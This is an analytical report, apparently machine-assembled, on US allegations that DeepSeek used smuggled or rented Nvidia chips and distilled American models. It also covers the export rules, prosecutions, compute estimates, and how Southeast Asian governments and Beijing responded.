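The rule also suited the administration, which was trying to preserve its truce with Beijing. BIS released it the day Trump left for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi. Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List that week would have singled out one of China's best-known companies. The rule instead puts most of the immediate burden on data-centre operators in third countries.

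### Bills in Congress

BIS has still not claimed the power to regulate remote access itself. The Remote Access Security Act would give it that power. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, and the House has passed it. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so export rules do not obviously apply, but a law on remote access could.

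Alongside bills on chip tracking and chip-making equipment, senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China. On 12 November 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, and colleagues forecast in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restrictions would advance much faster without Jensen Huang, whom they called the "biggest defender" of sales to China. Huang was back in his job eleven days later, but Nanos and colleagues still expected more legislation in December.

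### Prosecutions

On 8 December 2025, the day Trump promised to license exports of the H200, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty. According to prosecutors, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s without a licence between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two other men and alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, "Sandkyan".

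At about $31,000 per chip, $160 million would buy around 5,000 chips. The Information's sources gave a similar number for DeepSeek's cluster, but they described Blackwell chips, so the two sets of chips cannot be the same.

The Super Micro case of March 2026 is much larger. Prosecutors value the servers at about $2.5 billion but allege that only about a fifth, at least $510 million worth, went to China illegally, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Grunewald sees reason to suspect that the true share was higher, because OBON, the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia cloud partner, of running another smuggling operation. He and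 the Super Micro co-founder have pleaded not guilty.

No public account of these charges names DeepSeek as a defendant or as the buyer. The chips may have passed through several resellers, so prosecutors might not know who finally used them. They can convict a smuggler without knowing this, by proving that he knowingly exported controlled chips without a licence, so even a conviction may reveal nothing about DeepSeek.

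The Megaspeed investigation shows how slowly such cases can move. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected the company's sites with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, after the scandal.

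Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but Grunewald reports that two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but gave no number. If Nvidia is right, the largest suspected case of diversion may have been mostly ordinary renting.

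In early November 2026, the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to deal with crimes involving AI. On 17 November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked Attorney General Todd Blanche to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to smuggling. One of them was Chris McGuire, who had commented on the DeepSeek allegations in February. An unnamed source said Nvidia was not a target of any existing national security investigation.

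### The capacity of BIS

BIS has few resources for the work. In fiscal year 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees, who deal with all kinds of controlled goods. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth about 13 times that budget. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, partly meeting the House committee's request for more money.

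The new rule adds to the work of BIS, which now has to consider licences for five more countries, read monthly reports on chips for American companies there, and judge whether foreign data centres serve Chinese customers above the limit. The exemption for American companies removes the need for many applications. But a licence requirement depends on effective checks, and the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case were meant to fool a Commerce Department inspection.

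### How much of China's computing power is smuggled or rented

Grunewald's figure of almost half for smuggled and rented chips combined is hard to check because researchers have to estimate both indirectly. They disagree most about renting.

Some estimates of chip smuggling start from known cases. An early one, which Grunewald co-wrote for the think tank CNAS (2025), used a statistical model to extrapolate from those cases to the whole trade. Epoch AI later added up the missing or diverted chips in indictments and press investigations, then allowed for undetected smuggling. These estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, which researchers cannot determine from the known cases.

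Trade records provide separate evidence. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian records from 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. At $31,000 per chip, the difference would pay for about 100,000 chips, though some of it may come from errors or ordinary servers.

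SemiAnalysis instead tracks the production and destination of AI chips with its own model, which it sells to subscribers. Outsiders cannot fully check the result. Nanos and colleagues support it with Chinese and Taiwanese trade statistics, which they call "infallible", although they acknowledge that import and export figures never match exactly. They believe re-exports from the United States, not Malaysia, are the largest source of diverted chips.

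ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply of compute by adding lawful imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates only upper and lower bounds for the amount of remote access. Three of the six estimates in the table are in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power as the chips being counted.

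| Source | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000; 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI, cases | Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents; 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, trade records | Smuggled through Malaysia, 2024 to 2025 | More than $3 billion worth |
| Patel and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips in China by November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
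| ChinaTalk | All computing power available to China | 2.8 million H100 equivalents; 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Rented | 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents |

SemiAnalysis measures electrical power, which has to be converted into a number of chips. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If all the chips were Blackwells using 2 kilowatts each, the same power would run 750,000, equivalent to roughly 1.7 million H100s. Both results are well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but they may not conflict with it, because SemiAnalysis includes most of 2026 and Epoch AI stops at the end of 2025.

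Grunewald also cites a claim by two people who know Alice Huang that she helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. If that is true, one broker handled more than a third of Epoch AI's central estimate, even counting each chip as only one H100, so either she dominated the trade or the estimate is too low.

Combining the estimates gives a rough check on Grunewald's conclusion. Epoch AI found documented cases amounting to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, about a quarter of what China had obtained lawfully or made itself. That puts the lawful and domestic supply at about 1.2 million. Adding 660,000 smuggled and 670,000 rented, the lowest figure for renting, gives about 2.5 million, close to ChinaTalk's estimate. Smuggled and rented chips would make up 53% of that total, or 89% with the highest figure for renting, 9 million.

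"Almost half" is therefore plausible, but only if renting is near the bottom of its possible range. None of the estimates gives a separate figure for DeepSeek. According to the post on renting, cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they sell to Chinese customers or, as far as its author knows, report it to the US government. The November rule may begin to change that, because overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users.

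## Allied and third-country governments

DeepSeek's accusers described chip smuggling and rentals that ran through other countries, so Washington needed foreign governments to inspect shipments and question data-centre operators. Many governments restricted DeepSeek's app in 2025, usually over personal data or security, but these restrictions did not affect the chip trade. The governments that acted on chips were mostly in Southeast Asia.

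### Restrictions on the app

Italy was the first to act. Its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 which personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Taiwan, Australia and South Korea acted within the next three weeks, and a German regulator followed in June.

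| Government | Date | Measure | Stated ground | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Order to stop processing Italian users' data | EU data protection law (the GDPR) | Immediate effect; the Garante also opened an investigation |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Ban for government agencies and critical infrastructure | National information security | The cabinet confirmed a full ban for government agencies on 3 February |
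| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Removal from federal government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk, under the government's protective security rules | Private users could continue |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Suspension of new downloads | Personal data protection law | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Transfers of data to China without the safeguards the GDPR requires | The decision on removal lay with Apple and Google |

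Among these governments, South Korea's regulator established the most. In April 2025 it found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a Beijing company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped the transfers before the app returned. The finding was firmer than the House committee's claim about China Mobile because the regulator had questioned DeepSeek and received answers.

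Bans on official use outlasted the Korean suspension. Satter (2026) reported that many Western and some Asian governments had barred their institutions and officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy. The report appeared in an updated version of an April 2026 Reuters story that revealed an American diplomatic cable about distillation.

None of the five measures was based on the allegations about chips or distillation, although both were already public. OpenAI had said it suspected distillation before the Garante issued its order, and SemiAnalysis published its estimate of DeepSeek's chips on the day Taiwan announced its ban. Regulators had practical reasons to ignore these claims. The Garante can question a company about its privacy policy but has no authority over American export controls, and a breach of OpenAI's terms of use is a dispute between two companies.

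The grounds they chose also did not rule out using the models themselves. If a ministry downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers, its officials' prompts need not go to China, which removes the main privacy objection. Satter reported that DeepSeek's models had consistently been among the most used on international platforms for open models.

### The fraud case in Singapore

On 27 February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They accused the Chinese defendant of lying to server suppliers in 2023 about who would ultimately receive the equipment, and the Singaporeans of doing the same in 2024. Police and customs officers had searched 22 places and arrested nine people. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied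 the servers and that the equipment had then gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million.

The alleged crime in the Singapore case is lying to the supplier. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone broke American export rules or where the servers ended up, so Singapore could act without enforcing another country's law.

The charges did not name DeepSeek, but when the men appeared in court, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that the case concerned the suspected movement of Nvidia chips to the company. Shanmugam said he did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, and that Singapore had asked the American and Malaysian authorities for information. Public evidence traces the servers only as far as Malaysia. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the Super Micro case, $390 million would buy roughly 12,500 chips. That is enough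 to cover the 10,000 H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate, but many other Chinese companies could have used that many chips.

One of the accused is the Aperia chief executive, who has pleaded not guilty. A trial might reveal who the customers were.

The case is weak evidence that American accusations led Singapore to act. Shanmugam said the authorities had opened the investigation themselves after an anonymous tip-off. The House committee's letter about smuggling through Singapore came a month before the charges and may have added urgency, but the police may have begun work before the letter, since preparing 22 searches takes time.

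### Malaysia's permits and the allegations about Thailand

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for high-performance American AI chips leaving the country. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the permit covers exports, re-exports, transshipments and goods in transit. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

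Malaysia's permit requirement allowed its customs officers to act under Malaysian law against chip shipments that lacked a permit. Before that, a trader who sent servers from Malaysia to China might have broken only American law. But the requirement covers only shipments, so a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore with much of Malaysia's data-centre capacity, could still rent Blackwell chips to DeepSeek without a permit.

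The timing suggests that Malaysia was responding more to the threat of US chip restrictions than to the accusations. Ten days before Malaysia introduced the permits, Bloomberg reported that the US was drafting restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The House committee had already singled out Malaysia in its April letter to Nvidia, and a State Department official had alleged in June that DeepSeek had shell companies in Southeast Asia. Those claims may have helped prompt the US draft, but Malaysia acted only after its own chip supply was at risk.

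Thailand came under suspicion later, in 2026, when reports named the Bangkok company OBON as the recipient of servers in the Super Micro case and Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had used GB300 chips in Thailand. Neither allegation concerned DeepSeek. The Thai Commerce Ministry discussed licences and investment in its November assessment of the American rule. It stressed that the US had not banned sales and that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports came from the US, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026).

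The 0.7% figure greatly understates Thailand's exposure. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, but BIS controls them because an American company designed them. Servers assembled in Taiwan could therefore need an American licence and still count as Taiwanese goods in Thai statistics.

### Warnings about distillation

The State Department sent a cable to American diplomatic and consular posts worldwide on 24 April 2026, the day after Kratsios's memo and the day DeepSeek released a preview of V4. In it, the department told diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with their foreign counterparts. Satter, who had seen the cable, reported that it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and that the department had sent Beijing a separate message.

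The cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". As reported, it did not ask other governments to ban DeepSeek, prosecute anyone or share evidence.

The cable's arguments were aimed at foreign customers. According to the cable, models made by covert distillation score well on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, but do not match the full performance of the originals. It also accused the distillers of deliberately removing security protections and the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The claim about performance is in tension with the complaint that distillation lets Chinese companies catch up cheaply. It may also have persuaded few buyers, since companies can test whether a cheap model is good enough for their own work. The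 claim about protections is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can test how readily DeepSeek's published models give dangerous help, though such a test would not show whether distillation was the reason.

The phrase about neutrality and truth-seeking came from the Trump administration's domestic campaign against what it calls "woke AI". According to a critical commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington used the dispute over distillation to bring its domestic agenda into diplomacy. The wording gives that reading some support, but a domestic motive would not rule out a real complaint.

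Satter's reports on the cable mention no reply from any third government, though some may have answered privately. An advisory that US agencies issued in September 2026 is the clearest public sign of how far the warning spread, and it suggests there was little allied support.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies stated that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns to train both V3 and R1. Their accusation carries much more weight than the anonymous briefings because three agencies put their names to it and described the methods, including resellers known as "transfer stations" that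 hide customers' identities. It also goes beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI had shown publicly, since their records covered queries, not training. But the executive summary does not explain how the agencies know what DeepSeek trained on, and it gives only a combined total for all six developers.

No foreign agency signed the advisory, though allied agencies often sign American warnings about China. In August 2025, agencies from twelve other countries joined a US advisory on Chinese hacking of telecommunications networks. Washington may not have asked them this time, and the companies affected were all American, so allied agencies had less evidence of their own to contribute. Without foreign signatories, a ministry that read the advisory had only American agencies' word for the claim about R1.

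### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

BIS named Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as places with a high risk of diversion when it required licences for advanced chips going there. All five governments responded cautiously, and none was reported to have refused outright to comply.

The same day, a spokesperson for Singapore called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Two ministries then said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). EconoTimes reported that they were also talking to American officials about its scope and looking for ways to keep legitimate companies supplied.

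Malaysia did the most, and its position was the least settled. On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, it was already stressing its work with Singapore and the US against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). He planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, but only after Washington had formally communicated them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

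The Malaysian government was also checking whether Speedmatrix had lawfully re-exported chips it had brought into the country. A deputy minister promised a wider review of shipments with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the US for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, because his officials lacked proper records of the customers. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) and The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) both reported the request. The July 2025 permits cover chips leaving the country, so officials could not use them to identify importers. In April 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked Nvidia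 for a similar list of large customers in 11 Asian countries. If Nvidia gave it to them, nobody appears to have passed it to Malaysia.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on the same day that he was prepared to let the US require that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the US, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. These terms do not match the BIS rule, which restricts advanced chips going into Malaysia and the computing power that data centres there provide. Anwar may have been describing a separate condition from trade negotiations. He did not say what would happen if BIS refused a licence to a Malaysian data centre with Chinese tenants.

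The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that by 6 December Anwar had raised the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to discuss them with Indonesia's president. He thought a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case. He also sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effect on jobs.

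Indonesia was more relaxed. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said that most AI services used by the public fell outside the rule and that exporters could still apply for licences. Her ministry planned to agree a national position, enforce existing regulations and talk to Washington, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). She also urged data centres to find out who their customers were and what they were computing. The second check matters because the United States exempts recommendation systems. Hafid did not announce penalties for operators that failed to make these checks. On 2 December the government was still studying the effects and preparing a diplomatic approach (Liputan6's *AS Batasi Ekspor Chip AI, RI Siapkan Jalur Diplomasi* (2026)).

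Brazil had the least obvious connection to the accusations. None of the smuggling routes described in DeepSeek's case ran through it, and Lucas (2026) noted in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* that it was the only Latin American country on the US risk list. President Lula's government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026) warned in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the rule could delay both a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres encouraged by a scheme called Redata.

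### Persuasion and licences

Before November 2026, foreign governments had given Washington some help. Singapore had brought a fraud case and Malaysia had introduced permits. But neither measure stopped data centres from renting chips to Chinese developers, which was usually lawful and earned the operators money. Washington restricted these rentals through licensing. It did not need the agreement of any of the five governments, because their data centres depend on American-designed chips.

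Malaysia also responded faster to the threat of losing chips than to the accusations against DeepSeek. It introduced its permits within days of reports that the US might restrict its supply, and told data centres to comply two days after BIS released the rule. It also acted quickly when the US named suppliers. BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November. *US AI chip blacklist* (Goh, 2026) reported that by the next day Malaysia was urging its data centres to cut ties with all seven. For a year and a half, officials had accused DeepSeek of using shell companies in the region but had not publicly named any, so Malaysian data centres had no comparable list of companies to avoid.

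Enforcing a licence rule still requires local help. BIS has too few inspectors to watch five more countries, and Malaysian or Indonesian officials can visit a warehouse far more easily than American ones. If their governments come to see the rule as an attack on their industries, they may comply on paper but search less thoroughly. The exemption for American companies makes this more likely because, as The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) pointed out, it could give American cloud companies an advantage over local operators.

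These governments had a lot of money at stake. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled before BIS released the rule. Thailand's planned data centres are worth 750 billion baht and are exposed mainly through Chinese customers, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026).

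Southeast Asia's potential losses from US AI chip curbs are uncertain. *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (Thailand Business News, 2026) reports that between 32% and 63% of the region's data-centre capacity is linked to China. Operators might replace Chinese tenants with American or local ones if the share is near the low end, but near the high end they would have to replace most of their business. Thailand's central bank expected a limited impact under certain conditions, according to *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (Thailand Business News, 2026).

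Malaysia could not easily side with China either. Anwar put its exports to the US at RM100 billion, about $24 billion, and called both Trump and Xi friends. Greg Poling of CSIS, quoted by EconoTimes, expected companies in the region to find it "progressively harder" to work with both countries until they had to choose.

DeepSeek's free models gave governments another reason not to join a campaign against the company. A country with few AI developers can run and adapt the published weights without paying for an American service or depending on one that Washington could restrict, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

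Governments were also being asked to rely on evidence they could not inspect, such as Anthropic's private logs and the claims of unnamed officials. BIS gave no evidence in the text of its rule for including the five countries, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). DePue's analysis is the main evidence governments could inspect, but it could not establish whether the chips had ever been in Malaysia.

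## How DeepSeek and Beijing responded

DeepSeek left most of the accusations unanswered. Chinese officials replied, mainly through the commerce ministry, but they defended Chinese AI companies in general and discussed American policy more than the alleged facts. The actions of DeepSeek and Beijing are a better guide to their response than their statements. But few of those actions can be attributed to the accusations with confidence, because American export controls and China's campaign for domestic chips gave both of them other reasons to act.

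### What Chinese officials said

In each of six statements from 2026, Chinese officials accused Washington of politicising or abusing trade rules. They threatened to retaliate in four of the statements and clearly denied an allegation in one.

| Date | American action | Who replied | Denial | Complaint | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Unnamed official's claim about Blackwell chips | Embassy in Washington | None | Politicising trade and technology | None |
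| 4 June | Closing of chip "loopholes" | Commerce ministry | None | Abuse of export controls | None |
| 27 July | Possible sanctions over distillation | Commerce ministry | Yes | "AI hegemony" and a double standard | "All necessary measures" |
| 20 October | Homeland Security's order; sanctions over trade secrets | Commerce ministry | Implied | Discrimination against Chinese companies | "All necessary measures" |
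| 17 November | Remote-access rule | Foreign ministry | None | "Economic coercion" | "Necessary measures" |
| 17 November | Remote-access rule | Commerce ministry | None | Breach of the two leaders' consensus | "Countermeasures" |

None of the six mentions DeepSeek by name. The embassy's February reply, carried by Reuters, did not address whether there were Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, so it is consistent with the accusation being either true or false. The commerce ministry's remarks of 4 June, in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), were just as general and apparently concerned the BIS guidance on chips for Chinese companies' foreign offices.

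The ministry came closest to a rebuttal on 27 July, when American officials were reportedly considering sanctions over distillation. According to China Daily, a spokesperson said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and argued that Chinese models had come out around the same time as the leading American ones. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

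The argument about release dates is weak because developers can distill during post-training, which may be very short. DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU hours of post-training for V3 would have taken less than three hours on the whole cluster. Collecting answers from the other company's model takes longer, but a developer can do it during pre-training.

The ministry's claim that distillation is common practice had better support, since Lambert and other American researchers say the same. But an American start-up that wants to learn from DeepSeek's models can download them, whereas Anthropic had accused Chinese developers of using false accounts to get around a ban on access. The ministry did not address that accusation in its reported remarks. It also argued that Chinese companies did not distill American models, but if that is true, it hardly matters whether the practice is common.

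In October the ministry objected to Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek, but described it as a ban on AI products from Chinese companies generally. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) also quotes the spokesperson's objection to sanctions over the "so-called issue" of stolen trade secrets. The spokesperson credited Chinese AI's progress to long-term basic research and investment. That may well explain much of the progress, but it doesn't rule out copying by some companies.

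Beijing probably had good reason not to defend DeepSeek by name. If the foreign ministry had said that the company owned no smuggled chips, a single shipping record could have proved it wrong. A general complaint about export controls carries no such risk and also defends Alibaba and Moonshot.

Beijing's threats were more a response to penalties than to accusations. The embassy made no threats in February, when an official had only made a claim to a reporter. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" in July, once sanctions were under discussion. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported another warning of countermeasures in September, in case Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. China's retaliation that summer, an export ban on ten American companies, was also a response to a formal listing. Washington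 could therefore accuse DeepSeek with few diplomatic consequences.

### DeepSeek's silence

DeepSeek did not immediately answer reporters' questions about its alleged chips in June 2025, in December or on 23 February 2026. Two days later, it did not reply when Reuters asked about its sharing of V4 with Huawei, which was legal. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not commented by 29 October on a report that DeepSeek had trained a model on OpenAI's outputs, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

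DeepSeek did reply to the *Nature* referees about R1's training data and to the South Korean privacy regulator about user data. The referees could have delayed publication in a prestigious journal, and the regulator could have kept the app out of South Korean app stores. Journalists had no such power over the company. DeepSeek also replied to the Italian regulator, but only to reject its jurisdiction.

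This pattern makes DeepSeek's silence weak evidence of guilt. Suppose DeepSeek would ignore a reporter's question 90% of the time if an accusation were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Someone who gave the accusation a 50% chance of being true should then raise that to only about 53% if DeepSeek didn't answer. An innocent company may stay silent because answering one question can lead to more. A company that rented chips lawfully may want to protect the operator, which could lose its supply of Nvidia chips if the US government identified it.

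### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek had been unusually open about the hardware behind V3. Its technical report named the chip, gave the size of the cluster and broke down the GPU hours by training stage. The Select Committee, SemiAnalysis and Nvidia's staff all used those figures. DeepSeek disclosed much less about V4. Antipov wrote in the headline of his article on DePue's findings that the developers of all six models, including both versions of V4, had preferred not to reveal the secret.

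DeepSeek had already become less forthcoming in January 2025, when the public accusations had barely begun. Its paper on R1 left out the amount of computing power used. The accusations therefore may not fully explain the change, although the V3 disclosure had brought DeepSeek a great deal of trouble. Critics used it to argue that the company must be hiding something, and Moolenaar quoted the GPU hours in his complaint about Nvidia.

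The export controls explain the silence about V4 at least as well. DeepSeek could name the H800 freely because Nvidia had sold it legally in China, but naming a Blackwell chip would have raised the question of where the chip was, even if it was in a legal data centre in Malaysia. The admission might also have been awkward at home, since the Chinese government wanted its AI companies to depend less on American hardware.

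DeepSeek kept publishing its weights, the material that DePue later used to identify its chips. It released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists V4.1-Flash 1017, a 17 October upgrade, among new open models. This is weak evidence that the company had nothing to hide, because it may not have known that the weights contained a trace. DeepSeek also had a lot to lose by closing its models. By February 2026, users had downloaded them more than 75 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to Reuters.

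The October upgrade came out almost four weeks before DePue published his method, so DeepSeek's next newly trained model will be the first test of whether his findings made the company more secretive.

The Chinese government may come to limit this openness more than any American accuser does. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get its approval before sharing frontier AI models and some other technologies abroad. Brand and Lambert thought the reaction was overblown, because open-source technologies would be approved automatically. But the proposal would still give the ministry an approval procedure that it could tighten later.

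Some observers whom Brand and Lambert trust think the proposal is more about sales of Chinese technology companies to Western buyers. Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus earlier in the year. That concern does not obviously apply to DeepSeek, which Liang controls and has shown no sign of selling. Brand and Lambert describe nothing in the proposal that connects it to the American claims about chips or distillation.

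### V4 and Huawei

AI developers normally show a major model to Nvidia and AMD before its release so that the chip makers can help it run efficiently. DeepSeek had previously worked closely with Nvidia. Two sources told Reuters in February that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chip makers a head start of several weeks on V4 and had left out Nvidia and AMD. Reuters could not establish why.

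Reuters reported that people had expected V4 around the Lunar New Year on 17 February. DeepSeek released the preview more than two months later. Unless DeepSeek changed its mind in the meantime, Huawei had the model at least eight weeks before Nvidia's engineers could download it.

Early access mainly helps a chip maker run a finished model, so it is little evidence of how the model was trained. DeepSeek could have started V4 on Blackwell chips, as DePue's analysis indicates, and still wanted Huawei's chips to serve it to customers. The Huawei story and the Blackwell findings are therefore compatible. DeepSeek would have misled people only if it had claimed that it trained V4 entirely on Huawei hardware.

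The accusations might explain why DeepSeek kept V4 from Nvidia. On 28 January Moolenaar had published extracts from Nvidia's internal records about its work with DeepSeek. Sharing the model with Nvidia would have created more records for Congress to request. The timing roughly fits, since Huawei's head start must have begun in late January or early February.

DeepSeek also excluded AMD, which counts against this explanation because Moolenaar's letter was about Nvidia. Treating the two American companies alike fits a preference for Chinese hardware better than a wish to avoid one supplier's paperwork. Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that the decision was probably part of a wider government strategy to disadvantage American hardware and models in China. Neither of Reuters' sources reported an order from Beijing.

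Bajarin expected little harm to Nvidia and AMD. He said most businesses do not run DeepSeek's models and that AI coding tools had cut the time to adapt software to new hardware from months to weeks. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* similarly calls the decision perhaps more symbolic than significant. The decision could matter more to Huawei. Its customers needed a reason to accept slower chips, and they could now run a leading Chinese model on them from the day of its release.

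### Beijing's policy on Nvidia chips

In 2025 the Chinese government ordered a security review of Nvidia's H20 chip and asked AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July, the same month Washington promised to allow H20 sales again.

Self-reliance explains Beijing's resistance to the H20 better than concern about American restrictions alone, because each H20 that a Chinese company buys is an order that Huawei does not get. A government that was short of computing power and cared only about the restrictions would have welcomed the chips. The export controls also strengthened the case for self-reliance. Washington restricted the H20 in April and relented in July, which showed Chinese buyers how quickly an American official could cut off their supply.

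The smuggling allegations probably influenced Beijing's response indirectly. They helped create support in Congress for the Chip Security Act, and location tracking was one of the Chinese regulator's stated fears about the H20. American efforts to catch smugglers thus gave Beijing an argument against chips that Nvidia sold lawfully, though officials who wanted companies to buy from Huawei might have found another.

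The request left companies some freedom. AMD reported $390 million in quarterly sales of the MI308, its chip for running finished models, after Washington allowed shipments to China to resume. In February 2026, Reuters did not know whether DeepSeek had approval to buy either the H20 or the MI308.

It is harder to tell how much Beijing influenced H200 purchases. Few of the chips had reached the mainland by November 2026, but low sales alone do not show which government was responsible. Chinese officials may have kept the chips out, though in February Reuters attributed the stalled shipments to the safeguards that Washington had attached to its approvals.

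China also encouraged, and in some cases required, companies to use domestic chips. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* argues that American controls largely backfired by spurring China to build its own chip industry, but acknowledges that Chinese chips do not yet rival Nvidia's. Liang estimated that Chinese developers need two to four times as much computing power for the same result, which is why a company with a choice would hesitate to switch to domestic chips.

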